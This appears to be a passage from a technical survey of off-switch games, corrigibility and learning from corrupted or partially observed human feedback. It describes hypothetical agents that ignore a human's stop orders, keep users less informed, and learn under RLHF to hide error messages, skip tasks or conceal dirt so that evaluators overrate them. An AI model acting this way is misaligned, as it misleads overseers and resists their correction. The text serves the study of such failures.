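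A robot may continue despite a person's objections if it thinks she can be mistaken. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that its action is good (worth +10 rather than −20, as before) and treats her order to stop as advice that is wrong 10% of the time. One order multiplies the odds that the action is bad by nine, but the robot is still 99.1% sure that it is good, so it continues. It also continues after a second order, when it is 92.5% sure, and stops only after a third, when its confidence falls to 58%. The robot counts each order as new evidence only if it believes that her mistakes are independent. If it believes that she has misjudged this case, repeated orders give it no new evidence, and it continues however often she objects.

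### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human has all the relevant information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each player see only part of the situation. The human is perfectly rational, the two players have the same payoff, asking carries no penalty, there is one round, and both players know the rules. Even so, the best joint strategy can have the robot act without asking.

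In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works with only one of them, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. If the code doesn't run, the payoff is 0, and if it does, the payoffs are:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
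|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. On version 1.0, the user expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running the code, so she refuses. On version 2.0, she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The average payoff is 1.

The two do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking, since that loses at most 1, and asks only about the newer code. The user again agrees only on version 2.0. The code then runs in every case except the one where it would crash the computer, and the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, higher than under any other strategy.

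Garber and colleagues show that deferring is always an optimal choice if the assistant has no information beyond the human's. If the human has no information beyond the assistant's, never deferring is optimal. However, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, when the user knows only the first digit, the assistant always asks. When she knows the full version number, the assistant stops asking about one of its two types of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. With the extra digit, the two players can arrange for the code to run in every case except the worst one, which requires the assistant to act alone half the time.

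If the assistant can send messages that report everything it has seen, it can always defer to the human without loss. If it can send only a few different messages, adding one more can make it defer less often.

These robots do nothing wrong by the model's standard, because the user benefits when the assistant runs the older code without asking and would agree to this beforehand. The danger is that an assistant with mistaken beliefs about the payoffs would look the same to an observer. The results show that a designer can't judge a system's safety by counting how often it asks for permission, or assume that informing the user will make it ask more.

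If the human doesn't reason about why the assistant is asking, more information can leave her worse off. The assistant may then have a reason to keep her less informed, even when it wants exactly what she wants. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies this problem. An assistant interferes with observation if it chooses an action that gives the human a less informative view of the state than another available action would have.

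### Putting obedience first

One response is to stop deriving obedience from the robot's uncertainty and build it in. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate objectives, ranked by weight:

1. Wait for the human's approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid actions that permanently remove future options.
5. Do the task.

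The agent maximises a weighted sum, α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅, in which the gaps between the weights are large enough that no gain on the task can make up for a failure higher on the list. In the file-deletion game, the task payoff lies between −5 and 5, so acting without approval can improve it by 10 at most. Acting also reduces the first objective from +1 to −1. If α₁ is more than five times α₅, this loss outweighs any possible gain on the task. (The actual conditions are stricter, because they also have to allow for the other objectives.)

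Nayebi proves that in one round, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible actions, whatever each side knows and even if the human is sometimes irrational. This avoids the surprising reversals that Garber and colleagues found. It need not lower the average payoff in their game, because Nayebi's assistant can send messages. An assistant that always asks and says nothing else gets an average payoff of 1 instead of 7/4, but if it can truthfully report which code it has, the user approves only code that works, and the average payoff is (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

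Obedience doesn't guarantee a good outcome, and Nayebi proves that the two are logically independent. To show that the human benefits, the paper has to assume "vigilance", meaning that she switches the agent off whenever her information implies that the action is worse than shutdown, and "caution", meaning that shutdown is itself not harmful on average. In the running example, a robot that always waits earns 8 − 12*e*, which is negative when the human's error rate *e* exceeds two-thirds. The robot will now obey even if the human judges badly, but we still have to assume that she judges well for its obedience to be useful. This may suit designers who fear a disobedient machine more than an unhelpful one.

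The proofs also assume that the five objectives are nearly correct. If a system learns them from data, the probability of a safety failure in one round is at most proportional to the largest error across all possible histories. An agent looking for high scores will tend to find the histories where the learned objectives are most wrong, so keeping them nearly correct is a demanding requirement. Nayebi describes the remaining problem as the ordinary machine-learning one of covering enough cases with good data. Here, that means getting accurate feedback about obedience, honesty and the other objectives.

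The result for several rounds is much weaker than it looks. It requires certain safety margins to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times B_max, where γ is the discount factor and B_max is the largest possible size of the weighted sum. One of these margins is always less than α₄, while B_max is more than 4α₄, because the first three weights are larger than α₄. The requirement can therefore be met only if γ is below 1/9, so that a reward one step away counts for less than a ninth of an immediate one. The multi-round guarantee that the human benefits also requires the expected task reward in the worst safe case to be as large as the maximum for any single step, and even then it permits no error. The workshop version of Nayebi's paper claims a "complete formal solution" to the off-switch game, which describes the one-round result better than the multi-round one.

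### Learning from comparisons

Most feedback people give to AI systems is far simpler than an assistance game. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person sees two examples of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The system fits a reward function to many such choices and then trains the agent to maximise it. Developers have used this method and its variants to train many widely used language models.

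To turn choices into a reward function, the system needs a model of how people make mistakes. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality. Let G(*x*) be the return of behaviour *x*, meaning its total reward. The model says that a person prefers *x* to *y* with probability

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[G(*x*) − G(*y*)])),

where a larger β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, a person picks the better of two options 73% of the time if they differ by one point, and 95% of the time if they differ by three. The noisily rational human in the off-switch game follows the same formula, with β = 1/τ and with being switched off as the alternative.

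Human error is convenient for the system when its probability depends in a known way on the difference in return between the options. Under a logistic model, for example, if people choose *x* over *y* 73% of the time, the system can infer that *x* is worth one point more. Enough comparisons reveal the difference between every pair of returns, and therefore all the returns up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. The system needs the mistakes to learn the size of these differences, because if people always chose the better option, their choices would reveal only the order of the options.

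### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The calculation assumes that the person compares what the agent really did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study evaluators who see only part of it, such as what a log file records. Such an evaluator forms a belief B(*s* | *o*), the probability she gives to the state sequence *s* after seeing the observations *o*. She then follows the Boltzmann formula, using the return she expects under this belief in place of the true return.

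A standard RLHF system doesn't take this into account. It learns how good the behaviour looks to her and trains the agent to look good. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which the resulting policy can go wrong, both by comparison with the policy that is really best:

- Deceptive inflation: on average the evaluator overestimates the agent's behaviour by more than she would overestimate the best policy's, and the behaviour looks better to her.
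- Overjustification: on average she underestimates the agent's behaviour by less than she would underestimate the best policy's, but its true return is lower. The agent has paid too much to make a good impression, like a doctoral student who spends an hour's meeting proving how hard they worked and leaves no time to plan the next step.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" studies feedback from a human who sees only part of what happens. It proves that if each state always produces the same observation, and the policy that looks best to the human isn't truly best, then that policy has at least one of two faults relative to any truly best policy that doesn't also look best. One is deceptive inflation, where the human overestimates the policy's performance by more. The other is overjustification, where the human underestimates the policy's performance by less, but the policy performs worse. Neither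 fault requires an intention to deceive.

In one example, an agent has the task of installing software called CUDA on a user's computer. The agent can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with a command that hides error messages. The evaluator sees only the log. As illustrative values, a successful installation is worth 4, skipping it 0, a failure with a visible error −2, and a failure with a hidden error −4, because the user doesn't know anything is wrong. The installation succeeds half the time.

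The normal attempt is truly the best, with an average return of (4 − 2)/2 = 1. Hiding errors has an average return of (4 − 4)/2 = 0. But a hidden failure leaves nothing in the log about CUDA, and so does skipping the installation. Suppose that when the evaluator sees no message, she thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent hid an error and a 75% chance that it skipped the step. She then values the empty log at 0.25 × (−4) = −1, and the options look like this to her:

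| Option | True average return | How it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1 |
| Install normally | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 |

The agent learns to hide errors. This is deceptive inflation, because the evaluator overestimates the hiding policy by 1.5 on average and doesn't overestimate the normal installation policy at all. If she thought that more than half of all empty logs concealed an error, she would rate hiding below installing normally, and the agent would learn to install normally.

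More suspicion does not always help. In a second example, the agent installs the NumPy package, and the normal method writes to the log only if there is an error, so a successful installation looks the same as skipping it. The agent can also produce a long log that proves the installation worked, but the user would prefer not to read it. Suppose a quiet success is worth 4, a success with the long log 3, a failure −2, and skipping 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. The normal method is again the best, with an average return of 1.

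If the evaluator believes that only 10% of empty logs mean success, an empty log looks worth 0.4 to her. The long log looks best, at (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5, so the agent learns to produce it, which is overjustification. If she is more trusting and believes that 50% of empty logs mean success, an empty log looks worth 2, and the agent can get one every time by not installing anything. No level of trust makes the normal method look best, because skipping the installation produces the same empty log without the risk of a visible error. Lang and colleagues found the same pattern with their own values and a simulated evaluator. An agent trained with the standard method learned to produce the long log when the evaluator was suspicious and to skip the installation when she was trusting.

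The evaluator in these examples doesn't adjust her beliefs as the agent changes. If she knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, her average estimate of the policy would be right. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because someone who could do it would have little need to look at the log.

### Can the true return still be recovered?

If the system knows the evaluator's beliefs, it can do better than take her choices at face value. Lang and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons, her choices then determine the true return up to a harmless constant and a remainder called the ambiguity. The ambiguity consists of every change to the returns that a change in the reward function could produce and that averages to zero under her beliefs, whatever she observes. If the only such change is zero, the system can recover the true return up to the constant.

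In the NumPy example, a system that knows the evaluator's beliefs can recover the returns from her choices. Her beliefs leave some changes to the returns undetectable, but no reward function could produce those changes. This recovery fails in the CUDA example because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. The evaluator's choices therefore determine only an average of the values of the two cases. If she thinks the cases equally likely, her choices fit a value of 4 for each, but they also fit 100 for using the command and −92 for not using it. A system that settled on the second pair would train the agent to hide errors, even with a perfect model of her beliefs and unlimited data.

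Lang and colleagues tested both approaches with a simulated evaluator in four versions of these examples. The standard method failed to find the best policy in all four. A system given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. The theory had predicted that ambiguity would remain in one of those three, and they attributed the success there to luck.

Knowing the evaluator's beliefs approximately may be enough. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred returns. However, the constant of proportionality can be large. Suppose a robot sweeps all the dirt under a rug, and an evaluator watching a video thinks it 90% likely that the dirt is gone and 10% likely that it is under the rug. She values removing dirt at 1 and hiding it at −1, so the video looks worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to her. A system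 that assumes she saw what happened will conclude that hiding dirt is worth 0.8. If the system knows her beliefs, and has learned from other videos that removing dirt is worth 1, it can solve

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × *v* = 0.8

and find that hiding dirt is worth *v* = −1. But if it wrongly assumes that she was only 80% confident, it gets *v* = 0, and at 70% it gets *v* = 1/3. The less she suspects the truth, the more a small error about her beliefs distorts the result.

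Modelling beliefs about every detail of the environment would also be unrealistic, because people don't have such beliefs. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what the evaluator expects about the features that matter to her, such as whether the dirt is gone. Lang and Forré develop this idea by modelling the evaluator's beliefs in terms of her own ontology, meaning the features she uses to understand what happened, and they analyse the ambiguity that remains. They also study when one belief model can be used in place of another, a relation they call covering. This matters because designers are unlikely to have an exact model of anyone's beliefs.

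Designers who use a feature-based model still need to know which features the evaluator cares about and what she believes about them after each observation. They can't infer this from her choices alone. In the rug example, someone who is 90% confident that the dirt is gone and dislikes hidden dirt gives the same rating as someone who is 80% confident and doesn't mind it. Designers need other evidence, which they could get by asking the evaluator what she thinks happened, or by arranging a full inspection of some cases and comparing her judgements before and after she looks under the rug.

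## How much corruption can a learner withstand?

The No Free Lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues allows feedback to be wrong anywhere and in any way. Guarantees become possible again once a theory limits some aspect of the corruption, such as how often feedback is wrong, the total size of the errors, or the number of places where they occur. Someone still has to know that the limit holds, and it matters whether that is the learner or its designers.

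### Wrong labels, random and malicious

The oldest results of this kind concern supervised learning. Suppose a person labels photographs as huskies or wolves, and every label has the same chance η of being wrong, whatever the photograph shows. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird studied this kind of random noise in 1988. A rule that is really wrong on a fraction *e* of photographs disagrees with the labels at a rate of

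(1 − *e*)η + *e*(1 − η) = η + *e*(1 − 2η).

With a noise rate of η = 0.4, a perfect rule disagrees with 40% of the labels and a rule with a 10% error rate disagrees with 42%. The difference is 2 percentage points, instead of the 10 it would be with clean labels. The number of examples needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so the noise multiplies the data requirement by about 1/(1 − 2η)². That is 25 times as much data at η = 0.4 and 2,500 times as much at η = 0.49. At η = 0.5, the labels are random and no amount of data is enough. The learner can choose the rule with the fewest disagreements without knowing the exact noise rate, but it needs an upper limit below one half to know how many examples are enough.

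Michael Kearns and Ming Li instead considered malicious errors, where each example has some probability of being replaced by an adversary with any photograph and label it chooses. They showed that no method can guarantee an error rate below ε once the adversary controls a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the examples. For a target error rate of 10%, that fraction is about 9%.

To see why, suppose a learner receives 1,100 examples, of which an adversary controls 100. One photograph makes up 10% of the genuine examples, both in training and afterward, so 100 of the 1,000 genuine training examples show it with the right label. The adversary submits another 100 copies with the wrong label. The learner now has 100 copies with each label, and it would have the same if the other label were the right one. It has to guess, and a wrong guess gives it an error rate of 10%. With a million examples and the same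 fraction under the adversary's control, the labels would still be evenly split.

An adversary who corrupts 9% of the examples can make wrong labels outnumber right ones for some photographs, which random noise at 40% cannot do. Random errors are spread proportionally across all photographs, so the right label keeps its majority for each one, whereas the adversary concentrates every error in the same place. A labeller who always mistakes huskies for wolves also produces concentrated errors, though without hostile intent.

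### A budget for corruption

In a bandit problem, a few false readings can do lasting damage if they come early. For example, the robot that tries each room ten times and then settles will choose room B if an adversary changes its ten readings in room A from 0.8 to 0. Over 100,000 steps, it loses almost 60,000 in reward.

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, measure this interference with a budget. At each step the adversary can alter the reading that each room would give. The corruption at that step is the largest alteration in any room, and the total corruption C is the sum over all steps:

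C = Σₜ maxₐ |*r*_obs,ₜ(*a*) − *r*ₜ(*a*)|,

where *r*ₜ(*a*) is the reading that an accurate sensor would have given for option *a* at step *t*. The attack on room A costs the adversary only 10 × 0.8 = 8. The adversary knows everything that happened earlier and the probabilities with which the learner will choose each option, but it has to act before the learner's choice. The examples that Lykouris and colleagues have in mind include click fraud, fake reviews, and a restaurant that seems worse than it is while there is construction next door.

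If the learner knows C, it can add C/*n* to its margin of error, because a total corruption of C can't move the average of *n* readings by more than that. It then waits longer before it gives up on a room, but it waits just as long even when nobody interferes.

Their main algorithm doesn't need to know C. It runs several copies of a simple learner in parallel:

1. At each step, the algorithm chooses copy ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ, and gives any leftover probability to copy 1. Copy 1 therefore runs about half of the time, and copy 7 about one step in 128.
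2. Each copy keeps its own averages, using only the readings from its own steps, and drops a room once that room looks clearly worse than another.
3. When a copy drops a room, every faster copy has to drop it too.

Because the adversary can't tell which copy will run next, a copy that runs one step in 128 receives about 1/128 of the corruption. With C = 100, copy 7 can expect less than one unit, so it learns almost as if the sensor were accurate. The faster copies may already have dropped the better room by mistake. When copy 7 drops the worse one, they have no rooms left, and the algorithm falls back on the choice of the slower copies. This correction takes a long time to arrive, since copy 7 runs so rarely, and the regret in the meantime grows in proportion to C. With K options, of which option *a* is worse than the best by Δₐ, the total regret is at most of the order of

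Σₐ (KC + log *T*)/Δₐ

after *T* steps, leaving out further logarithmic factors.

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, improved this to about KC + Σₐ 1/Δₐ, again omitting logarithms, so small gaps no longer magnify the effect of the corruption. Their algorithm, BARBAR, never permanently drops an option. It works in periods, each roughly four times longer than the last, choosing apparently bad options less often and basing its estimates on the previous period's readings. Ignoring random noise, moving an estimate by 0.3 over a period of 10,000 steps requires at least 1,500 units of corruption, and the effect fades soon after the period ends.

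The constants in these bounds are large. For two rooms, 100,000 steps and 99% confidence, the published settings make BARBAR's first period about 20,900 steps long. The robot splits its choices evenly between the rooms during that period, which adds about 6,300 to its regret. With an accurate sensor, UCB1's regret bound for the whole run was 156. The result is more useful for showing how regret has to grow with corruption than as a recommendation for a robot with two rooms.

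No algorithm can remove the dependence on C. Suppose the adversary alters the reading by 0.3 in each room, so that the sensor reads 0.5 in both. If room A and room B are equally likely to be the better one, every policy loses an average of 0.3 a step while this lasts, the same amount by which the adversary alters each reading. Lykouris and colleagues give a similar example, in which the learner loses half of C.

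If the interference never stops, C and the regret both grow in proportion to time, so the loss per step doesn't shrink however long the learner runs. For example, the stuck sensor in room B is wrong by 0.8 at every step, whether or not the robot is there to see it, so C reaches 80,000 after 100,000 steps. Regret over that time can't exceed 60,000 anyway, so a limit of 80,000 adds no information. Corruption budgets are useful against rare or temporary interference, but not against a permanent fault.

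These algorithms can run without being given C, but a designer still needs an estimate of C to judge how strong their guarantee is, and the robot's readings may not provide one.

### Budgets when actions have lasting effects

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2025) extended the approach to MDPs. The agent acts in episodes of fixed length, and C is the number of episodes in which an adversary interferes. In those episodes the adversary can change both the rewards and where actions lead.

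Running fast and slow copies side by side no longer works without changes, because a fast copy may visit states that a slow copy never does, and the slow copy can't correct mistakes there. The algorithm therefore sometimes switches from a fast copy to a slower one partway through an episode, so that the slower copy learns about the states the faster one visits.

The resulting regret over *T* episodes is roughly (1 + C)√*T* + C², leaving out factors such as the number of states. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reduce it to √*T* + C, also without knowing C. Their method runs several algorithms that each assume a different value of C and divides the episodes among them according to how well each performs.

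With a million episodes and C = 100, the earlier formula gives a regret of 111,000 and the later one gives 1,100. With C = 1,000, the figures are about two million and 2,000. Two million is more than the agent could lose if an episode is worth at most 1. These figures ignore constants. When there are too many states to list, so the agent must describe them by their features, Wei and colleagues can achieve √*T* + C only with an algorithm that would take too long to run. Their practical version has a regret of about √((1 + C)*T*), or roughly 10,000 for C = 100.

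### Choosing at random among good options

A permanent fault eventually exceeds any fixed limit on the number of errors over time, but it may affect only a few states. Everitt and colleagues limit the number of corrupt states to *q*. That limit alone didn't protect their two idealised agents, which both pick the one state that looks best to them.

Their remedy is quantilisation, an idea they take from Jessica Taylor, which means choosing at random among options that are good enough. The agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one from the list with equal probability, and stays there. The guarantee needs the same easy environment as before. For *n* states, the argument goes as follows:

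1. By assumption, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ, so the list has at least (1 − δ)*n* members.
2. At most *q* of them are corrupt. In the worst case those are worth 0, and the others are worth exactly δ.
3. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least δ × (1 − *q*/((1 − δ)*n*)).
4. This is largest when δ = 1 − √(*q*/*n*), where it equals (1 − √(*q*/*n*))².

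Since no policy can earn more than 1 a step, the long-run regret per step is at most 1 − (1 − √(*q*/*n*))². (A fault that makes a good state read low can shorten the list, but it uses up one of the *q* corrupt states, and the bound still holds.)

| Share of states that are corrupt | Threshold δ | Regret per step, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
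| 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

With two corrupt states out of 100, the bound is 0.26, whereas the other two agents can lose 0.99 under the same assumptions.

Choosing at random helps because, in the worst case, the faults are in whatever state the agent prefers. If the faults were scattered at random, it would gain nothing. But in the examples that motivate the theory, such as the boat in its lagoon, the agent prefers the corrupt state because the corruption raises the reward it observes.

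The agent also has to randomise over the states it can reach rather than over its actions. Suppose 99 doors lead to a faulty room that gives a reward reading of 1.0 but is worth nothing, and one door leads to a good room with a slightly lower reading. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one will almost always end up in the faulty room, since even its random choices mostly lead there. A quantiliser with a low enough threshold chooses at random between the two rooms, so it has an even chance of picking the good one.

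The designers have to know roughly what share of the states is corrupt in order to set δ, and they have to be right that high rewards are common. In the building with 100 rooms, they would be wrong about the rewards, because every true value is below 0.9. One corrupt room in 100 gives a threshold of 0.9, and only the faulty room is above it, so the quantiliser goes there with certainty, like UCB1.

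The paper's own experiments have the same problem. They use grids of 25 squares, with one corrupt square that has an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal squares worth 0.9. The prescribed threshold is 0.8, so at least a fifth of the squares should have been worth 0.8 or more, and none of the grids meets that condition. With four goal squares, the quantiliser still averaged a true reward of 0.77, compared with 0.01 for Q-learning. With one, it averaged only 0.05. An even choice between the goal and the corrupt square would have averaged 0.45, so the agent can't have been choosing evenly. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 and 0.2 raised the average to 0.13 and 0.38, although the agent still had the same two squares to choose from.

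Most agents can't collect reward by standing still, so Everitt and colleagues define a version that chooses among policies, giving more weight to those that draw reward from many different states. The guarantee is weak for an agent that spends most of its time travelling, because little of its reward comes from any one state. But they expect the idea to help in the boat race, where circling in the lagoon scored only about 20% more than winning. An agent that accepted a score a fifth lower could choose from a large range of winning policies.

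### Faults that stand out from their surroundings

Quantilisation tolerates corrupt states without identifying them. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) gives conditions under which an agent can identify them from the readings. It assumes that true rewards change gradually, so that the rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between them. Corruption is "spiky" if the readings of corrupt states break this rule by more than the readings of any accurate state.

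Five rooms stand in a row, each 0.1 from the next. Room 2 is worth 0.6, but its sensor reads 1.0. The excess for a pair of rooms is how much the difference between their readings exceeds the distance between them.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Total excess | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The algorithm sorts the rooms by total excess and starts with the highest, room 2, which it marks as corrupt. It then checks room 1. All of room 1's excess came from the comparison with room 2, so it has none left once room 2 is excluded, and the algorithm stops. Mancuso and colleagues prove that this procedure finds exactly the corrupt states whenever their assumptions hold.

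The agent can then estimate what room 2 is worth from its neighbours. Room 3 is worth 0.7 and is 0.1 away, so room 2 must be worth at least 0.6. A similar comparison with room 1 shows that room 2 is worth at most 0.7. The agent uses the lower figure as the reward for room 2. If some optimal policy never enters a corrupt state, an agent that maximises these corrected rewards will behave optimally.

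In two five-by-five grids, a standard reinforcement learning method that treated observed rewards as true collected an observed reward of 73 but a true reward of 48. With the correction added, it reached a true reward of 64, the same as an agent trained on the true rewards, though it needed about twice as many episodes. The corrected method worked even in the grid where every optimal policy passed through corrupt squares, a case the theorem didn't cover.

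This requires the designers to supply the distances, so they must know in advance how quickly the true reward can change from place to place. If the distances are too small, the agent will treat a real cliff edge as a broken sensor, and if they are too large, it will miss faults. In the original two-room building, the true rewards differ by 0.6, so the distance between the rooms must be at least 0.6. With the stuck sensor, the readings differ by only 0.2, so nothing looks wrong. A fault that spreads smoothly over a group of neighbouring rooms could escape detection in the same way.

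### When most of the evaluators are wrong

Designers can also compare several people's judgements of the same thing. Suppose ten evaluators rate the two rooms. All of them give room A its true value of 0.8, but eight rate room B at 1.0 and only two give its true value of 0.2. Room B's average is 0.84, so the robot prefers it. The median often protects against extreme ratings, but here it is 1.0, even further from the true value. With four biased evaluators instead of eight, the median would have been 0.2. Using the median limits the effect of a minority's ratings, however extreme, but doesn't correct a bias that most evaluators share.

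Ghasemi and Crowley prove that this failure is general. If the action that evaluators rate highest is truly worse than the best action by Δ, then any algorithm whose regret in observed reward grows more slowly than time has a true regret of at least

*T*Δ − O(√(*T* ln *T*))

after *T* steps. They call this "objective decoupling", and UCB1 with the stuck sensor is an example. Established methods for combining unreliable judgements, such as the Dawid–Skene method, estimate each person's reliability from how well they agree with the others, so a biased majority makes the truthful minority look unreliable.

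Their alternative, Epistemic Source Alignment, judges the evaluators against a small set of axioms. An axiom is a fixed fact or safety rule that the designers can check without asking anyone, such as "lava is harmful". The agent begins by trusting all evaluators equally and then repeats the following steps:

1. It acts and receives a rating *y* from every evaluator.
2. With some probability, usually 10%, it also checks an axiom and receives a value *z* for what it has just done.
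3. After a check, it multiplies its trust in each evaluator by exp(−η|*y* − *z*|), where η (a different quantity from the label noise above) sets how quickly trust changes, and rescales the results to add up to one.
4. It learns from the average of the ratings, weighted by trust.

With η = 0.5, one accurate check in room B changes the robot's choice. The eight biased evaluators are wrong by 0.8, so their combined share of trust falls from 80% to about 73%, and room B's estimated value falls from 0.84 to 0.78. If biased evaluators disagree with the axioms by at least γ more than truthful ones do on average, their share of trust after *t* checks is at most (number biased/number truthful) × exp(−ηγ*t*). In this example, the bound is about 7% after ten checks.

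Ghasemi and Crowley tested their method with 80% of simulated evaluators biased. In a grid with lava and a worthless "candy" square that the biased evaluators praised, agents that used the mean or median of the feedback went for the candy, while agents that used their method learned to avoid it. A simulated hopping robot also learned to hop although most evaluators penalised movement. In a bandit problem with ten options, Dawid–Skene did very well when 20% of the evaluators were biased but failed when most were. Their method worked in both cases, but no method worked when all the evaluators were biased.

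These results depend heavily on what the axioms cover. In the grid, the attraction is the candy, but the axiom concerns the lava. The method catches the biased evaluators because they also rate the lava at −1 when its true value is −50. If they had rated the lava accurately and misrated only the candy, the checks would have given the agent no reason to distrust them. The check also reveals nothing unless the agent steps into the lava during training.

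Another theorem covers evaluators who adapt their lies to keep the agent's trust. It assumes that the axiom gives an unbiased estimate of the true reward, with an average error of σ, and shows that evaluators whose bias exceeds 2σ will lose influence. Ghasemi and Crowley infer that the remaining liars are effectively harmless, but this doesn't follow. If σ = 0.3, an evaluator can rate room A 0.35 too low and room B 0.35 too high without exceeding the limit, which is enough to reverse the order of the rooms. Such evaluators would still gradually lose trust if the axiom's errors were symmetric, but the errors can be asymmetric. Suppose the axiom returns only 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, and room A passes 80% of the time, so that the axiom is right on average. An evaluator who truthfully reports 0.8 then differs from it by 0.32 on average, while one who exaggerates and reports 1.0 differs by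 only 0.2, so the exaggerator gains trust and the truthful evaluator loses it.

The assumption of an unbiased estimate is also much stronger than the description of axioms as sparse facts and safety rules suggests. In the hopping-robot test, the published settings list the true reward as the signal for the checks. An agent that receives the true reward on a tenth of its steps could learn from those steps alone, though more slowly. The test therefore shows how a little reliable feedback can make a lot of unreliable feedback usable, but it doesn't show that a few general rules would be enough.

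Ghasemi and Crowley say the method's main limitation is that people must write the axioms by hand, and they propose automating the discovery of axioms. The source of the new axioms would then need its own guarantee. If a system learned axioms from the same ten evaluators, eight of whom overrate room B, it could easily adopt the majority's mistake as an axiom and start to treat the two who were right as unreliable.

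## Does it help to collect feedback separately from the agent's actions?

The robot with the stuck sensor can learn about room B only by going there. Everitt and colleagues call this kind of state "self-observing". If a fault makes the reading in a self-observing state too high, nothing the agent observes elsewhere can contradict it.

Feedback is decoupled if the agent can receive it without being in the state, or taking the action, that the feedback is about. This helps a person choosing a restaurant, for example, because she can ask someone who has eaten there.

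### Reports about other rooms

Everitt and colleagues add decoupled feedback to their corrupt reward MDP, a model with separate true and observed rewards. In each state *s*, the agent receives a report about a randomly chosen state *s*′, possibly *s* itself. The report names *s*′ and gives a value for its reward, R_*s*(*s*′), which is blank if the agent can't learn about *s*′ from *s*. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which every report about a state other than the current one is blank.

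In a corrupt state, the agent can receive false reports about any state, but in every other state it receives only true ones. This would fit a robot whose radio receiver fails in certain rooms.

The paper's example has two states, each worth 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them is corrupt.

| | Reports in state 1 | Reports in state 2 | True rewards that remain possible (state 1, state 2) |
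|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled feedback | state 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | state 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary reward | state 1 is worth 0 | state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the agent can conclude that the answer is (0, 1), because any other answer would require both states' reports to be false, which it knows is impossible. With ordinary reward, it can rule out only (1, 0), because (0, 0) would require a fault only in state 2 and (1, 1) a fault only in state 1.

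The example works because the reports agree. If state 1 had reported that state 2 was worth 0, the agent would have one report against another and no way to choose. The general theorem therefore asks for more. Suppose that at most *q* states are corrupt and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Then some policy learns every true reward in a finite expected time, provided that for each state at least one of these conditions holds:

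- The agent can observe its reward from a state known to be safe.
- The agent can observe its reward from more than 2*q* states.

One safe state is enough because its reports are always true. Without a safe state, the agent takes a majority vote, which requires more than 2*q* reports. At most *q* of them are false, so the true reports, which all give the same number, are in the majority. If one state may be corrupt, the agent needs three reports about each state.

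Under the policy in the proof, the robot wanders at random until it has heard every available report. For a building with 100 rooms, each one step from all the others, the proof's upper limit is 40 billion steps. This limit is very loose, since a robot that went to a random room at every step would hear reports for all 10,000 combinations of location and subject in about 98,000 steps on average.

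A second theorem shows that, under the same conditions, the regret per step of the CR agent, which maximises expected true reward, shrinks to zero, whereas with ordinary feedback it could stay close to 1. The reports eventually rule out all but one answer, so a poor prior delays the agent but doesn't mislead it permanently. In the 100-room building with one stuck sensor, three reports about each room would be enough to avoid the faulty room, where UCB1 and the quantiliser both ended up.

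### Which kinds of feedback meet the condition?

Everitt and colleagues use the theorem to compare four ways of teaching an agent.

Ordinary reward does worst, because the agent can observe each state's reward only from that state. It meets the condition only if there is no corruption.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning does somewhat better than ordinary reinforcement learning, because a human's choice gives the agent evidence about the rewards of the states that choice could lead to, as well as the current one. But those states are usually only a few steps away, so the agent may get evidence about a given state from too few other states to outweigh corrupt feedback.

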